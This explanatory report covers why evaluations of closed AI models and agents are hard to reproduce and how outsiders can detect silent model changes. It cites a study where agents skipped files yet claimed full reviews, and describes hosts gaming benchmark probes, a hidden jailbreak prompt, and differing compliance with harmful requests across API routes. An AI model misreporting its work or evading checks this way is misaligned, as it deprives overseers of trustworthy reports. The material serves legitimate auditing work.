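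OpenAI's GPT-5 system card gives safety scores for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main` but does not say which dated snapshot produced them, so API customers who select `gpt-5-2025-08-07` cannot tell from the card whether the scores apply to it. Anthropic came closest to tying its results to a specific release. It ran the evaluations for Claude Opus 4.7 on the final released snapshot, although some of the dangerous-capability figures are the highest result across several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Even then, customers have to trust that the model named in the API response is the one that ran, unless the vendor offers cryptographic proof.

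Documentation can also be wrong. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports four cases in which an API behaved differently from its documentation. In one, the output exceeded a documented length cap 39-fold. Aliases also moved during the audit, so the paper requires auditors to log the model name returned with each response. This takes almost no effort and catches openly labeled switches, such as the one in Codex, but it cannot catch a change that leaves the name unchanged.

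### What vendors promise about versions and retirement

Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, offers both fixed and moving model names. It usually keeps its "stable" Gemini versions fixed but moves its "latest" aliases to new releases. *The Transparency Debt Created by Undocumented Model Updates* (tairc) reports that Google promises advance notice of breaking changes to those aliases. DeepSeek kept the single name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months, and users could follow the changes in its release notes.

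Customers can miss a model change even when the vendor announces it. Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes how, in January, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B, an entirely different model. The company had announced the switch publicly, but a program that used the old name would have kept running and received responses from the new model.

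All of these promises end when the vendor retires the model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) read providers' policies and found notice periods of zero to six months. The policies are in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. In both cases Facchini could check, the provider had not kept to its notice period.

Facchini also measured how quickly an audit can go out of date. In September 2025 he had four models decide whether to invest in startups, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, providers had retired two of the models and withdrawn another from the access route he had used. The remaining model was still available under the same name, but the extra investment it gave to founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. This is one model and one kind of decision, and Facchini could not see what the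 provider had changed. Every model favored elite graduates in every round of testing, so the direction of the bias stayed the same, but the original estimate of its size was out of date for the remaining model.

Another host sometimes still offers a model after its vendor has retired it. Anthropic removed Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud service listed it for another 143 days. Evaluators can use this extra time to repeat an old test, but they should be careful about treating the hosted version as the same system, since a host may add its own layers. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

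Replicate, another host, makes a stronger promise. It labels each deployment with a content hash, a short code computed from the deployed files, so the code changes if the files do. Customers can keep calling old versions by their hashes. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing comparable at any of the other companies they examined.

### Why the products change so quickly

Most of the deliberate changes had ordinary commercial motives. Anthropic wanted Claude Code to respond faster, cost less and write less. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. Facchini points to competition on capability and cost, which gives every provider a constant reason to retrain, redirect and retire its models. Customers benefit from much of this change. The ability to edit ChatGPT's prompt on a Sunday night also let OpenAI reduce the harm from the sycophantic update before the full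 rollback was ready.

Vendors can also have safety reasons to make changes quickly. Anthropic told Fortune that it keeps refining its classifiers to respond to new threats. A vendor that learns of a way around its filters has good reason to fix the flaw before telling anyone, and a detailed description of the fix might help attackers find another flaw.

These reasons support acting before giving notice much more strongly than they support never giving notice. Abraham and Bucknall propose that vendors log every change to prompts, classifiers, routing or tools within a fixed period, and carry out a full new evaluation only when a change noticeably affects dangerous capabilities or refusals. Under this rule, a vendor could still fix a fault at once and log the change later. The thresholds are hard to set, and Abraham and Bucknall offer theirs only as illustrations. They also expect that vendors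 could tune their systems to stay within limits on a known set of test questions while behavior drifted elsewhere.

After the Claude Code episode, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to the agent's system prompt. It also promised waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might make the agent less capable. A gradual rollout limits how many customers a bad update reaches before someone notices, but two outside evaluators can then test the same agent at the same time and get different versions of it.

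## Why do repeated tests of the same agent give different results?

An agent's results vary even when the vendor changes nothing. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 software problems taken from GitHub. They tested three models in two harnesses, at two settings each, and ran the whole set ten times for each combination. For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two of the models ran on servers the researchers controlled, so no vendor could have changed them between runs.

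Those scores average over 500 tasks, which hides most of the variation. In one combination, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a typical attempt. Given five attempts, it would solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. For more than a third of the tasks, the five attempts would include both successes and failures.

### Chance in the model and on the server

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The serving software usually picks each token at random, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favors likelier tokens. At temperature 0 the software always picks the likeliest token, so the same question should get the same answer every time.

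Setting a model's temperature to 0 often doesn't make its answers identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that an open-weight Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

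The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities at busy and quiet times. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model outputs.

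Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The better version of this fix slowed a job from 26 seconds to 42. Only the company running the server can apply the fix, so someone testing a closed agent can't remove the variation themselves.

### How a few words become a different outcome

Small differences in wording matter more for an agent than for a chatbot, because an agent acts on what it writes and the differences can grow with each step. Bjarnason and colleagues describe a model that had to add a feature to Django, a toolkit for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model guessed which file to search, later put its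 new code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

That is one pair of runs, and much could have gone differently later on. But runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. Setting the temperature to 0 delayed the split (from the 5th token to the 56th in a typical pair of DeepSWE-preview runs) but didn't make the final scores any steadier. The experiment left out compaction, in which a harness summarizes the older parts of a long conversation to save space. Many commercial agents use compaction, and it may add more variation.

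Results also vary for agents that browse because websites change. In the price comparison from the first section, a supplier might change a price, sell out, move a button or add a cookie notice between two runs. A slow page might load in time for one run but not the next. Bjarnason and colleagues tested code repairs, so their figures don't include this variation. An evaluator can use saved copies of the sites or cut the agent off from the open web. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, cut off web access for a test of file reviews. Both methods make the results easier to repeat, but the results no longer show how the agent handles real websites.

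Averages can be stable even when individual runs differ. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy et al., 2026) ran a closed social network of 50 agents ten times from identical starting conditions. Of 37 overall measures, 32 were stable across the ten runs. Only some of the close pairs that formed in one run formed again in others, although more did so than chance would explain. Evaluators therefore need repeated runs to estimate how often an agent does something alarming, because a single transcript shows only that it can happen.

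### The same model in a different harness

Two laboratories testing the same model can get results that differ by far more than chance would explain, because they used different harnesses. In the coding experiment, Mistral's Devstral-2 solved about 64% of tasks in one harness and 35% in the other.

The test setup also affects the scores of the strongest current models. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, but only with a special test setup, as Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026*. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

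ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two setups, using results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
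| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A tester using the standard harness would conclude that reasoning effort matters enormously, while one using the adapted harness would conclude that it hardly matters. ARC Prize lists one score per combination, so the small gaps in the right-hand column could easily be noise, but the gap between the columns is too large to be noise.

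In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had similarly reported that preserving reasoning and turning on compaction tripled the scores of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI prefers the higher number, but ARC Prize's own results for the later model also support the claim that such settings affect scores.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, while the adapted one shows what a model can do with the memory features its vendor built for it. Customers using ChatGPT or Codex get neither harness.

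### Errors in the grading

Evaluators also have to decide whether each run succeeded. A program can check whether repaired code passes its tests, but for less clear-cut tasks evaluators often use another AI model as the grader. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, and used Gemini 3.1 Pro to mark the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 then rechecked the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly right. This suggests the grader rarely failed correct answers, but the audit could not catch wrong answers that the grader had passed. The paper calls the grader deterministic because it ran at temperature 0, but the Feynman experiment gives some reason to doubt that this setting makes a model deterministic.

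Human graders also disagree with each other. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people independently scored 168 images, and two of them gave the same score 58% of the time on average. The automated grader agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with each other, so a fifth human would not have made the scores more reliable. Agent transcripts may be easier or harder to judge than images.

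Random grading errors make results noisier. Consistent errors are harder to detect because they don't add variation. If a grader always accepts an agent's confident claim that the job is done, it will repeat that mistake however many times the test is run.

### What 16 successes in 20 runs can show

Suppose an agent succeeds at the price comparison in 16 of 20 runs. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 80%, but a somewhat better or worse agent could easily have got the same result. The 95% Wilson interval gives a range of plausible rates. It includes every true rate *p* that satisfies

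|*p* − 0.8| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/20)

The square root is the typical chance error in a 20-run average when the true rate is *p*, and chance errors exceed 1.96 times that size only about 5% of the time. Solving for *p* gives a range of about 58% to 92%.

A simpler textbook formula puts the observed rate under the square root, but it fails when an agent succeeds in every run. After 20 successes in 20 runs, it gives a range of 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval gives 84% to 100%, which is more sensible for so few runs.

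If a customer needs the agent to succeed eight times in a row, its true success rate is 80%, and the runs are independent, the chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The chance is about 1% at the bottom of the Wilson interval and about 51% at the top. So 20 runs are too few to tell whether the agent would get through all eight jobs about half the time or almost never. More runs narrow the interval slowly. With 160 successes in 200 runs, it would still extend from 74% to 85%.

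The arithmetic also assumes that the runs are independent, which is optimistic for a closed agent. Twenty runs on one afternoon may all use the same broken website. They may also keep reaching the same misconfigured server, as happened to some Claude users in August 2025. The uncertainty is then greater than the formula calculates.

*Humanity's First Exam* shows how much scores can fall when a model has to be right every time. Its questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers to each question and calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four variants four times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged only 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. The stricter standard also widened small gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6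 points on one try and by 29.4 points on all 16.

These failure rates are not typical, because the team kept only questions that at least one of its trial models got wrong. The test also used single questions with no tools. An agent's task can involve dozens of steps, which gives it more chances to make mistakes, although it may also notice and correct some of them.

The same data show why repeated runs of one task are poor evidence about other tasks. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, its 97.8% success rate on one try would have produced 16 straight successes only about 70% of the time. It actually succeeded 16 times in a row 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors came from a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Repeating any given question mostly produced the same result.

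Results can differ even between close variants of a question. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 failures in 108 attempts. The other three variants had 11 failures in total. Kelly and colleagues therefore calculate their margins of error by resampling whole groups of questions. Treating each model's 3,264 answers as independent could make the margins too narrow.

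Running the price comparison 20 times with the same three suppliers gives a decent estimate of how well the agent handles those suppliers. An evaluator who wants to know how well it compares prices in general would usually learn more from running 20 different comparisons once each.

### Three kinds of reproduction

People use "reproducible" to mean at least three different things. The strictest is that a study can be rerun exactly, with the same inputs to the same served system. Because results vary by chance, even a perfect rerun should match the original only within the range of that variation. Once a vendor retires a closed model, outsiders can't do an exact rerun because they never had the weights.

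Many published studies used closed models that are no longer available. *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (Dong, Locatelli and colleagues, 2026) examined 74,029 papers on language technology, of which 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, vendors had shut down at least one of the closed models used in 34.3% of those papers, and all of them in 1,348 papers. These counts are probably too low, because many papers name their models too vaguely to trace.

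Reproduction can also fail when the model is still running. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) started with 69 articles that used OpenAI's services. The team could attempt to reproduce only five, and partly reproduced two of them.

Evaluators can instead repeat a study's method on the current product, as Facchini did with his startup investment test after a year. Customers often care most about how the current product performs. If the finding holds, it probably didn't depend on one version. If it doesn't, the original may have been wrong, the product may have changed, or either result may have been due to chance.

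The third option is to recheck the saved records. Anyone with the original transcripts can grade them again and redo the statistics, even after the model is gone. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) logged every model call so that readers could recalculate its figures without calling the models again. It also recorded that Google's alias `gemini-flash-latest` pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash during the study, in July 2026. Kelly and colleagues found that within months Google had retired that model and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The Gemini calls can no longer be rerun on the same model, but readers can still check the analysis. A recheck cannot show whether the saved runs were typical or whether the researchers saved every run.

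### What evaluators can do, and what remains unfixed

Running a test repeatedly is the basic way to reduce the effect of chance. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between two coding agents takes about nine full runs of the benchmark for each agent, and a one-point difference takes 36. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness cost $26,098, so ten runs would cost about $260,000. Repetition doesn't correct for a biased grader or an unrepresentative harness. If the runs are spread over several weeks, the vendor also has more time to change the agent before they finish.

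Saved transcripts let others check the work if they include every action and result. The agent's own closing summary is not an adequate replacement. Smyth and colleagues asked twelve models to review sets of files, and in 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file. The recorded tool calls showed that in 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. With a closed agent, even a full transcript omits the hidden instructions and the router's decisions, and researchers cannot use it to answer a question that nobody thought to ask at the time. Sharing files also does not guarantee their quality. Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Software Engineering*, checked 640 papers and found that official badges for shared materials often showed only that the materials existed, and did not reliably show that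 they worked.

Evaluators should also record the exact version, but Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of mentions of closed models specified an exact snapshot. They also want authors to record the access route and plan for the model's retirement. Authors could release the raw outputs, name an open-weight substitute, or state that exact replication will become impossible. Evaluators testing an agent should also record its harness version and reasoning effort. Even then, the safeguards and the router can change while the recorded version name stays the same.

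An evaluator can use a downloaded open-weight model as a fixed comparison by running the same tasks on it and the closed agent, then repeating both runs later. If both scores fall, the cause is probably a change in a website, the grader or the evaluator's own software. If only the closed agent's score falls, a change by the vendor becomes more likely, though the drop could still be due to chance. The evaluator has to keep both the open model's weights and its serving software fixed, because either can affect the scores. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares five serving programs running the same open models for this reason. The comparison helps explain a change in the closed agent's scores, but the open model's scores cannot replace them.

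The most formal proposal is *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It argues that the conference should require a "drift-audit artifact" from papers whose main claims rely on a model behind a vendor's API. This small package of files contains a set of probes, a script that reruns them at limited cost, and a machine-readable record of how the authors got their results. The probes check behavior that should stay the same, such as whether the model still refuses a certain request or formats a tool call correctly. The paper also asks vendors to publish machine-readable changelogs and to give behavior its own version numbers.

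Such a package would let later readers check, with little effort, whether an old result may no longer apply. It could not restore the old behavior or identify which layer had changed, and it would miss any change its probes didn't cover. A single failed probe might also be due to chance, so the package's script would need to be run several times. The script would stop working once the vendor retired the model.

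## Can an outsider detect that a closed model has changed?

An outsider can often detect that a closed model has changed, provided they started collecting responses before the change and the change affects ordinary requests. Some methods cost only a few dollars a year for each model. But they work best on a bare model accessed through an API, and none of them can show what the vendor changed.

### Comparing two samples

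The evaluator sends a fixed set of inputs, called a probe set, on two different dates. Responses vary even when the model stays the same, so a difference between the two batches doesn't prove that the model has changed. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 queries to hosts of two open models with random sampling turned off. The responses never exactly matched those from the team's own copies of the models.

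The evaluator therefore needs a statistical test. Let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the earlier system gives response *y* to input *x*, and let *Q*(*y*|*x*) be the same probability for the later system. The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed:

*P*(*y*|*x*) = *Q*(*y*|*x*) for every probe *x*

A test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change. Evaluators usually set the false-alarm rate, written α, at 5%. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change of a given size, so a test with 80% power misses a change of that size one time in five.

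A test with low power will usually find nothing, whether or not the vendor changed something. Even a powerful test covers only the inputs it used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which compared resellers' models with the official versions, warns against treating a pass on its tests as proof that a reseller serves the right model.

### Why task scores are a costly detector

The obvious approach is to give the agent the same tasks on both dates and compare its success rates. Suppose the true rate falls from 80% to 70%. The number of independent runs needed on each date is approximately

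*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₂ = 0.7, this gives 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 runs on each date. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 runs on each date. With only 20, the evaluator would have roughly a 10% chance of detecting the fall from 80% to 70%.

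Task scores are a slow way to detect a change because each run may take an agent many minutes and yields only a pass or a fail. They can also miss changes. When Cai and colleagues compared models with versions compressed to 8-bit numbers, the scores barely changed. Llama-3-70B's score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, fell from 78.2% to 77.8%.

The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). That is little money for a company, but running an agent through long tasks costs much more than having a model answer benchmark questions.

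### Testing every day

Repeating a test raises the chance of a false alarm. If an evaluator runs an independent test at the 5% level every day for 30 days on an unchanged agent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, the evaluator should expect about 18 false alarms.

The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For a year of daily tests, this limits each test's false-alarm rate to about 0.014%. Real changes then become harder to detect, so catching the fall from 80% to 70% on a given day would take about 800 runs instead of 290.

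Sequential tests don't require the evaluator to decide in advance how many times to check the results. Suppose the evaluator knows that the agent's old success rate was exactly 80% and wants to detect a fall to 70%. The evaluator starts a running score at 1 and multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875 after each success and by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5 after each failure. If nothing has changed, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 0.875 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of the score ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

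The evaluator can therefore check after every run and raise an alarm when the statistic reaches 20, and the total chance of a false alarm stays at or below 5% however long the monitoring lasts. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that applies the same rule to a model's work as it proceeds, raising an alarm at 1/α, where α is the maximum false-alarm rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that the guarantee also holds if auditors decide when to stop based on what they have seen so far.

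If the success rate has already fallen to 70% when monitoring starts, the score takes roughly 110 runs on average to reach 20. That figure is optimistic, since a real evaluator can only estimate the old rate. The score also shrinks while the agent behaves normally, so a change that comes after months of monitoring takes longer to detect. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) instead treats monitoring as change-point detection, which looks for a shift at an unknown time. Detecting the shift sooner means accepting more false alarms.

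### Comparing the text of responses

Comparing the full text of responses uses more information than marking each one pass or fail. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed an early method for this in *Model Equality Testing*. In their main experiments, they asked models to continue 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages and collected 250 responses from each of the two systems being compared, an average of ten per passage.

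The method measures the similarity *k* of two responses to the same passage by counting the positions at which their text matches. If *y* and *y*′ are responses from the earlier system and *z* and *z*′ are responses from the later one, the distance between the systems is

average *k*(*y*, *y*′) + average *k*(*z*, *z*′) − 2 × average *k*(*y*, *z*)

If nothing has changed, responses from different dates should be about as similar as responses from the same date, and the distance should be near zero. To find out how large a distance chance alone could produce, the evaluator can run a permutation test, shuffling the date labels many times and recalculating the distance each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled distances are at least as large as the real one, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis that nothing has changed.

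In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed or watermarked versions of open models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints from nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1.

Gao and colleagues could run Meta's Llama weights themselves as a trusted reference, but vendors of closed models never supply such a copy. An evaluator can still use the same test to compare a closed model's responses today with last month's, as the researchers suggest, but cannot tell whether last month's system was the one the vendor had advertised.

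Later results were less encouraging. Cai and colleagues found that the test's power stayed below 20% when they compared three smaller models with their compressed versions. The test had more power on 70-billion-parameter models, but only when most responses came from the compressed version.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the text. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a token, and it reveals small shifts that may not change the chosen word. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use a very cheap test in which they send the single letter "x", ask for one token of output, and record the log probabilities returned.

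These numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, so the evaluator repeats the request and averages the values for each token. The test then compares the averages from the two periods:

*S* = (1/*T*) × Σ |*a*ᵢ(before) − *a*ᵢ(after)|

Here *T* is the number of different tokens returned and *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i*. A permutation test again shows whether *S* is larger than chance would explain.

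To measure sensitivity, the team made 290 altered versions of five small open models by training them further, adding random noise to their weights, or removing some weights. The table compares the new method with Model Equality Testing and a test based on 100 algebra questions. The middle column gives the chance that an altered model gets a higher change score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

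| Method | Ability to separate altered from unaltered models | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on OpenAI's API prices for GPT-4.1. They cover one sample per prompt each hour, so the evaluator has to wait for enough samples to run a test.

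Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months in 2025, comparing each day's 24 responses with the previous day's. Because they did not know when real changes had occurred, they set a strict threshold, flagging a change only if *S* was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models hosted by various companies.

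They found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is some evidence that OpenAI kept those API models stable, but the strict rule would have missed small shifts, and the team did not monitor ChatGPT.

Only 23% of the endpoints reached through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues listed OpenAI as returning them in March 2025, but listed Anthropic as not returning them. Agent products typically show customers text and actions but not token probabilities. Vendors can also accidentally block detection methods that rely on one-token requests. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, which ruled out such requests there.

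### Looking for near-ties

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents the same group's next method, which needs no log probabilities. The method searches for inputs on which two candidates for the first output token are almost exactly tied. At temperature 0, rounding on the server leads sometimes to one token and sometimes to the other. A tiny change to the model can break the tie, after which only one token appears.

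To find these "border inputs", the evaluator sends many very short random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one first token. The evaluator then picks five, samples each 50 times as a baseline, and later sends each one three more times to check for a change.

Three requests are too few to show a change from any single input. Even if the two tokens are still tied, all three requests will return the same token one time in four (2 × (1/2)³). But all five inputs would do this in the same check only about once in 1,000 checks. In their live test, Chauvin and colleagues also counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days.

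The method scored 0.9 on altered open models, measured on the table's scale, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature 0, scored 0.61 at the same cost. The team found eight lasting changes while monitoring 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days. One was Together AI's announced switch between Mistral models, mentioned earlier.

These endpoints cost an average of $0.38 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, so monitoring an expensive frontier model would cost more. The method depends on seeing the first token the model generates, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. A commercial agent may also hide its reasoning, and its customers often can't set the temperature.

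### Methods that need a trusted reference

The rank-based uniformity test needs a trusted local copy of the model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) designed it to audit the APIs of companies that serve open-weight models, and describe it in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. For each of 100 ordinary user prompts, the evaluator gets one response from the API and 100 from the local copy. The evaluator then uses the local copy to score how unexpected the wording of each response is. At each step, the local copy ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appeared.

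The evaluator next finds where the API's response falls among the 100 local scores. If both models are the same, it is equally likely to fall anywhere, so the 100 positions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. After sorting these positions from *r*₁ to *r*ₙ, the evaluator measures how uneven they are:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*ᵢ]²

A large test statistic is evidence that the models differ. Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power over every possible share of substituted responses, from none to all. The result was 0.86 to 0.90 when the API secretly added a jailbreak prompt (instructions meant to bypass a model's safety training). It was 0.39 to 0.64 for versions compressed to 4 bits and only 0.05 to 0.13 for 8-bit versions. So the test is good at finding a hidden prompt of this kind but poor at finding mild compression. Nobody outside the vendor can run it on a closed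 model, because it requires the model's weights.

An evaluator without a local copy of a model can sometimes use a trusted endpoint as the reference instead. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares a reseller's responses with those from the model's official source. The evaluator asks five questions, 50 times each, that require the model to choose from a list, such as a set of numbers or colors. Models choose some options more often than others, and these patterns differ between models. The evaluator uses a chi-squared test to compare the counts for each question with a stored reference, then combines the five results so that strong evidence from one question can count heavily.

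The experiment covered 16 models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The test reliably distinguished nearly all pairs of models. An audit of 250 requests cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models with reported costs. Someone monitoring a vendor directly has no source more trustworthy than the vendor to use as a reference, but could save the vendor's earlier responses and compare new ones against them.

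*One Token Is Enough* (2026) applies a similar idea to 165 models and reports a 7.3% error rate when false alarms and misses are equally common. That may be good enough for a one-time check, but daily monitoring at that rate would produce about 27 false alarms a year.

| Method | Can an outsider use it on a closed model? | What the API has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Task scores | Yes, with earlier scores | Completed tasks |
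| Model Equality Testing | Yes, with earlier responses | Text |
| Log-probability tracking | Yes, with earlier values | Token probabilities |
| Border inputs | Yes, with earlier responses | First token and a low temperature setting |
| Rank-based uniformity test | No, it needs a local copy | Text |
| Finite-choice questions | Yes, with earlier responses or a trusted endpoint | Text |

### Two routes under one name

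Evaluators can also send the same requests through two routes at the same time. If the results differ, the cause cannot be a change made between one test and the next. The experiment mentioned earlier, which found the unexplained "STRICT REFUSAL" rule, used this design on Google's `gemini-3.1-pro-preview`.

On June 11, 2026, the researcher sent 100 harmful requests through OpenRouter and, in the same period, identical requests to Google's own API. Eleven AI graders judged the responses. By their median ratings, the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. About 14 runs on each side would be enough to detect a gap this wide with 80% power.

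A stricter measure counted a response as compliant only if it had an explicit acceptance tag. By this measure, only the OpenRouter response complied on 51 requests, and only the Google response complied on none. In a repeat on June 14, the counts were 54 and 0. The measure exaggerated the ratio between the routes because Google's responses often left out the tag, but the graders, who read the full text, also found that OpenRouter's responses complied more often.

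As a control, the researcher also sent the requests through OpenRouter twice. About 19% of responses were compliant each time. Nine were compliant only in the first run and nine only in the second, so the method was not creating a gap by itself.

The researcher next selected two routes within OpenRouter, labeled Vertex and AI Studio. Both reported the same dated version of the model, but by the strict measure it complied with 27% of requests through Vertex and 2% through AI Studio. Compliance under that version name also changed over time, with rates of 57%, 57%, 35%, 39% and 19% in five OpenRouter runs over twelve days. Sampling noise alone is very unlikely to explain a drop that large.

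The researcher declined to say what caused the gap between the routes. Turning off Google's adjustable content filters made no clear difference, so they probably weren't responsible. But the routes could have had different weights, hidden instructions or settings. OpenRouter might also have altered the requests before passing them on, and nobody outside could verify its route labels. The experiment covered only one model name and one unusual prompt, which told the model to be as helpful as possible, so it shows that such a gap can happen but not how often.

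### Changes the tests can miss

A vendor or reseller could recognize the probes and treat them differently. Cai and colleagues describe a dishonest host that detects known benchmark questions, sends them to the real model and answers all other questions with a cheaper one. A probe that is just the letter "x" would be easy to spot. Ordinary user prompts, as in the rank-based test, are harder to recognize. An evaluator can also keep some probes private, but this makes it harder for others to check the result.

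Partial rollouts are a more ordinary problem. If a fraction *q* of requests goes to a new version, the responses follow a mixture:

*P*(mixed) = (1 − *q*) × *P*(old) + *q* × *P*(new)

Cai and colleagues found that when 20% of the responses came from a compressed model, Model Equality Testing flagged a difference about as often as it would by chance. More samples can help. In simulations with 250 requests, Miao and colleagues estimated what fraction of responses came from each model, with a typical error of about six percentage points for an even mixture. However, this required stored responses from both models, and an outsider usually has none from a version the vendor hasn't announced.

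Their calculation also assumes that each request is assigned to a version independently. Vendors may instead assign whole accounts to a new version. If 5% of accounts get the update, an evaluator with one account has a 95% chance of never reaching it, however many requests they send. With 20 separately assigned accounts, the chance that at least one gets the update is 64%, though the vendor's terms may not allow one person to hold that many.

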